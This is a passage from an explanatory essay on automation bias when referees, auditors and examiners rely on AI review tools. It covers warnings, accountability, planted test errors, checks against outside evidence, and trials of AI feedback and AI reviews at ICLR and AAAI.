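The warning may have had a delayed benefit. When the researchers switched the AI off in the third experiment, people who had worked with it still repeated some of its errors. The error rate was 24% for those without a warning, 15% for those with one and 6% for those who had never had the AI. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than those who had never had the AI. A referee who has long used a tool that never flags missing data might similarly stop checking for it, and a warning might help prevent that.

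A more specific warning could be more useful. In Litvak's test with planted errors, the seven errors that every AI system missed were all omissions, so a journal could tell referees that tools rarely flag missing information. The three experiments did not test such warnings.

### Making reviewers answerable for accuracy

Reviewers may check more carefully if they expect to explain their decisions. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this with students in a flight simulation, holding different groups accountable for different aspects of the task. Students accountable for their overall performance and those accountable for the accuracy of their decisions both made fewer omission and commission errors.

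Making people accountable for their overall performance was therefore enough in this experiment. But in the simulation, poor decisions lowered that performance immediately. A patent examiner's overall performance may depend mostly on how many applications they finish, and a wrongly granted patent may go undiscovered for ten years. An examiner who is accountable for output could reasonably rely on the tool more.

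In their review *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. Accountability works best when people know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it to an audience, don't know what that audience thinks, and expect it to care about accuracy and how they reached their decision. Telling an auditor after a scandal that they were responsible meets none of these conditions.

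Telling reviewers that they are responsible for their work may also have little effect. ICML's rules made reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, yet many used models in forbidden ways. A journal could instead tell referees beforehand that an editor will pick one claim in the paper and ask how they checked it. An audit firm could do the same with a figure in the accounts. Asking takes a few minutes, but the editor has to know the paper to judge the answer.

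Accountability can also bias reviewers toward one kind of error. If reviewers have to answer only for the defects they miss, they can protect themselves by objecting to everything. If they have to defend only their objections, as quality reviewers at the US patent office largely did, they have a reason to stay silent. Random rechecks of approved work can make reviewers answer for missed defects as well as their objections.

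### Planting defects in real work

Reviewers may also get worse at finding defects simply because they see fewer of them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Those searches took seconds, so the figures don't apply to manuscripts. But they suggest that a submitter's AI could make the remaining defects harder to find by making defects rarer.

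Airport security faces the same problem, because almost no bag contains a bomb. Screening software therefore adds images of guns, knives or explosives to the X-ray scans of real bags, a method called threat image projection. After the screener flags or misses one of these images, a message reveals that it was artificial. A miss does no harm because the threat isn't in the bag. The method is meant to keep screeners alert, and it lets supervisors measure how often screeners detect the added threats.

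An equivalent for peer review might work like this:

1. With the authors' permission, the editor inserts an error into the referee's copy of the paper and keeps the original.
2. The referee reviews the paper as usual, with whatever tools the journal allows.
3. Once the report is in, the editor reveals the error, removes any criticism of it and asks whether it affected the referee's recommendation.

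Planting a test error is harder in a paper than in an X-ray scan. A false number in the results can make a sound conclusion look unjustified, and the referee may spend hours on a problem that doesn't exist. Submitters and reviewers would both have to accept some deception. Planting a false precedent in a court brief would be unacceptable, because a judge might rely on it.

Planting errors in papers can't reliably measure individual referees, because each referee reviews too few papers. A referee who finds the planted error in two of five papers could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. A journal that collected 400 reviews of papers with planted errors could estimate its overall detection rate to within about 5 percentage points. That estimate would be a much better basis for choosing a review tool than asking referees whether they like the tool.

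A journal could also use planted errors to measure the share of unflagged errors that reviewers still find, which determines whether a tool helps. The journal would hide the tool's warning about a planted error and check whether the reviewer notices the error without it.

Planting errors in the tool's output instead of the document takes less work. Suppose an audit tool summarises 50 leases, and the firm changes the end date in one summary. An auditor who opens that lease will see the right date. The firm reveals the change before anyone relies on it, and over a year it learns how often its auditors open the leases. Occasional false summaries might also keep auditors checking when the tool is otherwise reliable, as students in the flight simulator watched a routine more closely when its reliability varied.

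### Checking against outside evidence

A second model may share the first one's errors, even if it comes from another model family. None of the six remedies that Mueller tried made panels of models judge papers both independently and better. Four checks address shared errors in another way, by comparing the document with something that neither model produced.

| Check | What it can expose | What it leaves untested |
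|---|---|---|
| Look up each citation | Invented sources, false quotations | Whether the source is right, or whether the authors left out a better one |
| Rerun the authors' code | Results that the code does not produce | Whether the code does what the paper describes |
| Recompute figures from the data | Wrong totals, averages or tests | Whether the data are real and the method is suitable |
| Have Lean check a formal proof | Invalid steps | Whether the formal statement means what the authors say |

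An invented court case may have a plausible name and fit the argument perfectly. This can mislead every model that judges the case by reading the brief, but it doesn't make a search in a database of decisions more likely to miss the invention. There is therefore little reason to expect the two miss rates in the joint-miss formula to rise together.

A clean result from looking up references is also easier to interpret than one from a second model. When a reviewer looks up all 60 references and finds them, they exist, whether or not the submitter ran the same check earlier. If submitters start running such checks themselves, reviewers will find fewer errors because the submissions will contain fewer.

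In Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, a small program verifies every step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds. But someone has to translate the theorem into Lean, and the program can't check whether the translation is faithful. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 in Lean gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0 in the standard library. An author who overlooks such a convention can prove a statement that differs from the one in the paper. A definition might also be so strict that nothing satisfies it, in which case a theorem about everything that satisfies it is trivially true.

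A reviewer can then concentrate on the definitions and the statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof. But if a model translated the theorem and the reviewer asks a similar model to check the translation, the second model can make the same mistake as the first and miss the error.

Recomputing results has a similar weakness, because running the authors' code again reproduces any mistake in it. Writing new code from the paper's description is a stronger test, but the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment wrote their programs separately and still made some of the same mistakes. The best outside evidence comes from a different source, such as a customer who confirms a contract or a laboratory that repeats a measurement.

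Zubeldia and colleagues let AI tools run code or retrieve the cited papers, and found that these checks can help. The main obstacle is access. Referees often don't have the data, rerunning a large experiment may take weeks of computing, and much of what matters in a paper, such as whether a question was worth asking, can't be looked up.

### AI feedback on the reviews

A conference can also use AI to give feedback on the reviews instead of the submissions. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 that covered nearly 45,000 reviews. The researchers selected about half of them for feedback from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. About an hour after a referee submitted a review, the system privately sent feedback that the referee could ignore. It suggested how to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed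 to passages that might answer the referee's questions, and flagged rude remarks.

Referees revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 pairs, but these pairs came only from reviews whose referees had adopted most of the suggestions. The acceptance rate was not significantly different for papers whose reviews received feedback.

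The trial does not show that referees found more defects, because Thakkar and colleagues did not count defects. They also designed the system not to suggest new criticisms. It could still have helped indirectly by making comments more specific, since an author can do more with "the proof assumes that the function is bounded" than with "the theory is weak". It could also prevent false alarms. One referee asked how a method performed on the Llama model, and the feedback pointed to a table that seemed to contain the answer. The referee then asked about a newer version of Llama and a specific dataset. But the system rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because it had to be certain and quote the paper when it did so.

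A later study of the same system also suggests that the feedback affected wording more than judgement. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 of the referees and interviewed nine. Just over half of those surveyed had revised their reviews, mostly by adding explanations or clarifying their comments. One wrote that they had changed some language, "but not my decisions". More experienced referees were less likely to revise, and several found the suggestions too general.

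Referees in the interviews wanted help with harder parts of the job, such as finding out whether a paper recycles ideas from 20 years ago. A system that did this would check the paper against outside evidence, and its effect on missed defects would be easier to measure. But the sample was small and self-selected, and more than half of those surveyed had at most a master's degree.

The ICLR system avoided one risk of automation bias because referees had to finish their reviews before they saw any feedback. But if referees came to expect the feedback, they might submit rougher reviews and rely on it to identify what to fix.

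### A labelled AI review for every paper

The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers sent out for full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The conference labelled them as AI reviews and did not replace any human reviewers.

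Biswas and colleagues tested an AI system that reviewed each paper in five stages, including one for correctness and one for significance. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. The test used 783 errors that a model had planted in papers from the previous year's conference. The system found 64% of them, compared with 43% when a model was asked once to review the paper. The significance stage found 53% of the errors about a paper's significance, but the finished review mentioned only 45%. The system dropped some errors when it combined its notes, so reviewers might benefit from seeing the notes as well.

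In a survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage for identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews more likely to contain errors of their own and to dwell on minor issues. The committee members' answers suggest that the two kinds of review complement each other:

| Statement about the AI review | Agreed | Disagreed |
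|---|---|---|
| It found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It overlooked points a human would probably have caught | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper | 13.8% | 55.6% |

The last answer could mean that the AI didn't sway reviewers, which would be good if the AI was wrong and bad if it had found a real error. It could also mean that the AI mostly confirmed what reviewers already thought. The survey was voluntary, and people may not notice how much a review influenced them.

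The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, which seems wise. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which four of six OpenAI models accepted nearly all of 137 papers from a conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions.

Every paper received an AI review, so the pilot had no comparison group. Human reviewers may have read less closely because they knew an AI would also review the paper, or more closely because they didn't want to miss something it would find. Verma also points out that the pilot provides no information about the human reviewers' own use of AI. If some of them used a similar model, their reviews may have missed the same problems as the official AI review. A future conference could withhold the AI review from a random half of its papers, tell reviewers beforehand whether each paper will get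 one, and compare how many planted defects the reviewers find in each half.

### Disclosing AI use

Submitters could help reviewers by disclosing how they used AI, but only if the disclosure is specific. A reviewer learns very little from "We used AI to improve this manuscript." It would be more useful if submitters named the model, listed what they asked it to check and what it flagged, and identified the parts nobody checked by hand. A reviewer could then choose a different kind of tool, spend less time on arithmetic that a program has already recomputed, and read the unchecked parts closely.

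In the invented example with 100 defects, the review tool that worked best had the opposite strengths to the submitter's tool, but real reviewers seldom know tools' strengths that precisely. It would also help editors if reviewers disclosed which AI tools they used. If three referees raise the same objection after using the same model, the editor should give it less weight than if they had reached it independently.

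None of the experiments and trials described here tested whether disclosure helps reviewers find more defects. Disclosure might reduce detection if referees treat "checked with AI" as a guarantee and check less carefully. It could also lead them to penalise authors who admit using AI, without looking any harder for errors. One referee interviewed by Chen and colleagues suggested showing what percentage of a review came from AI. That might make AI use more acceptable, but it wouldn't show which claims anyone had checked.

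Disclosure also depends on honesty. Some ICML 2026 reviewers admitted in an anonymous survey that they had broken the ban on LLMs, but people who break a rule are unlikely to report it under their own name. A conference that wants accurate disclosures would probably have to allow some uses of AI and promise not to hold them against the paper or the reviewer. It could also ask for records that are easy to verify, such as the log of a code run or the Lean file for a proof, since a reviewer can rerun the code or recheck the proof without trusting the person who supplied the record.
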